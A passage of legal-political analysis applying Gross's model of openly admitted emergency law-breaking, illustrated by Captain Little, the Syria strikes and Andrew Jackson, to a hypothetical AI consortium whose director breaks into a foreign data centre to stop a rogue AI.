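Gross gives the example of George Little, an American naval captain. During hostilities with France, Congress had allowed the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. President Adams's order also covered ships coming from them, and Little helped capture a Danish vessel that had left one. In 1804 the Supreme Court made him pay damages, because the president could not authorise a seizure that Congress had not. Congress repaid him in 1807, though the seizure remained illegal.

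Suppose the director of the consortium broke into a foreign data centre to stop a rogue AI. Under Gross's model, the director would have to report the break-in at once, hand over the records and accept that it was illegal. The members and the country affected could then decide whether to excuse it. They might pay for the damage even if they approved. Since nobody would have changed the charter, the consortium's lawyers would find it harder to cite the break-in as a precedent.

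Westbrook (2019), in *Legality and Morality in International Law*, applies the model to relations between states, with other governments taking the place of the public. Westbrook's example is the missile strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018, after chemical weapons were used there. Most international lawyers considered the strikes illegal, but ten governments endorsed the 2017 strike at the Security Council the next day, and only Iran, Syria and Russia expressly condemned it as unlawful. Many governments supported the 2018 strikes without calling them legal, while twelve said they were unlawful.

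Westbrook reads this as support for a justified exception that left the law intact, but Gross's model requires those who break the law to admit it openly. The attacking countries did not, and Britain said the 2018 strikes were lawful. They also had little to fear from an unfavourable judgement, since the United States, Britain and France can each veto Security Council action. Westbrook acknowledges the danger that states could come to use emergencies to escape any check on their power.

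Gross's model would have the same weakness if nobody could punish the consortium. Captain Little needed Congress to repay him, but a consortium with its own income, no rivals and control of its own computers would not need anyone's forgiveness. Its members would have to keep a way to enforce their verdict, such as the halting controls, and the charter would have to remove the director's immunity for illegal acts in an emergency.

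The members would also need a deadline, or they might never reach a verdict. Gross notes that Congress took 29 years to refund the fine General Andrew Jackson paid for defying a judge in New Orleans in 1815. A rule could require the director to resign unless the members approved the break-in within, say, 60 days. Their approval would excuse only that break-in, so the next director to attempt one would face the same risk.
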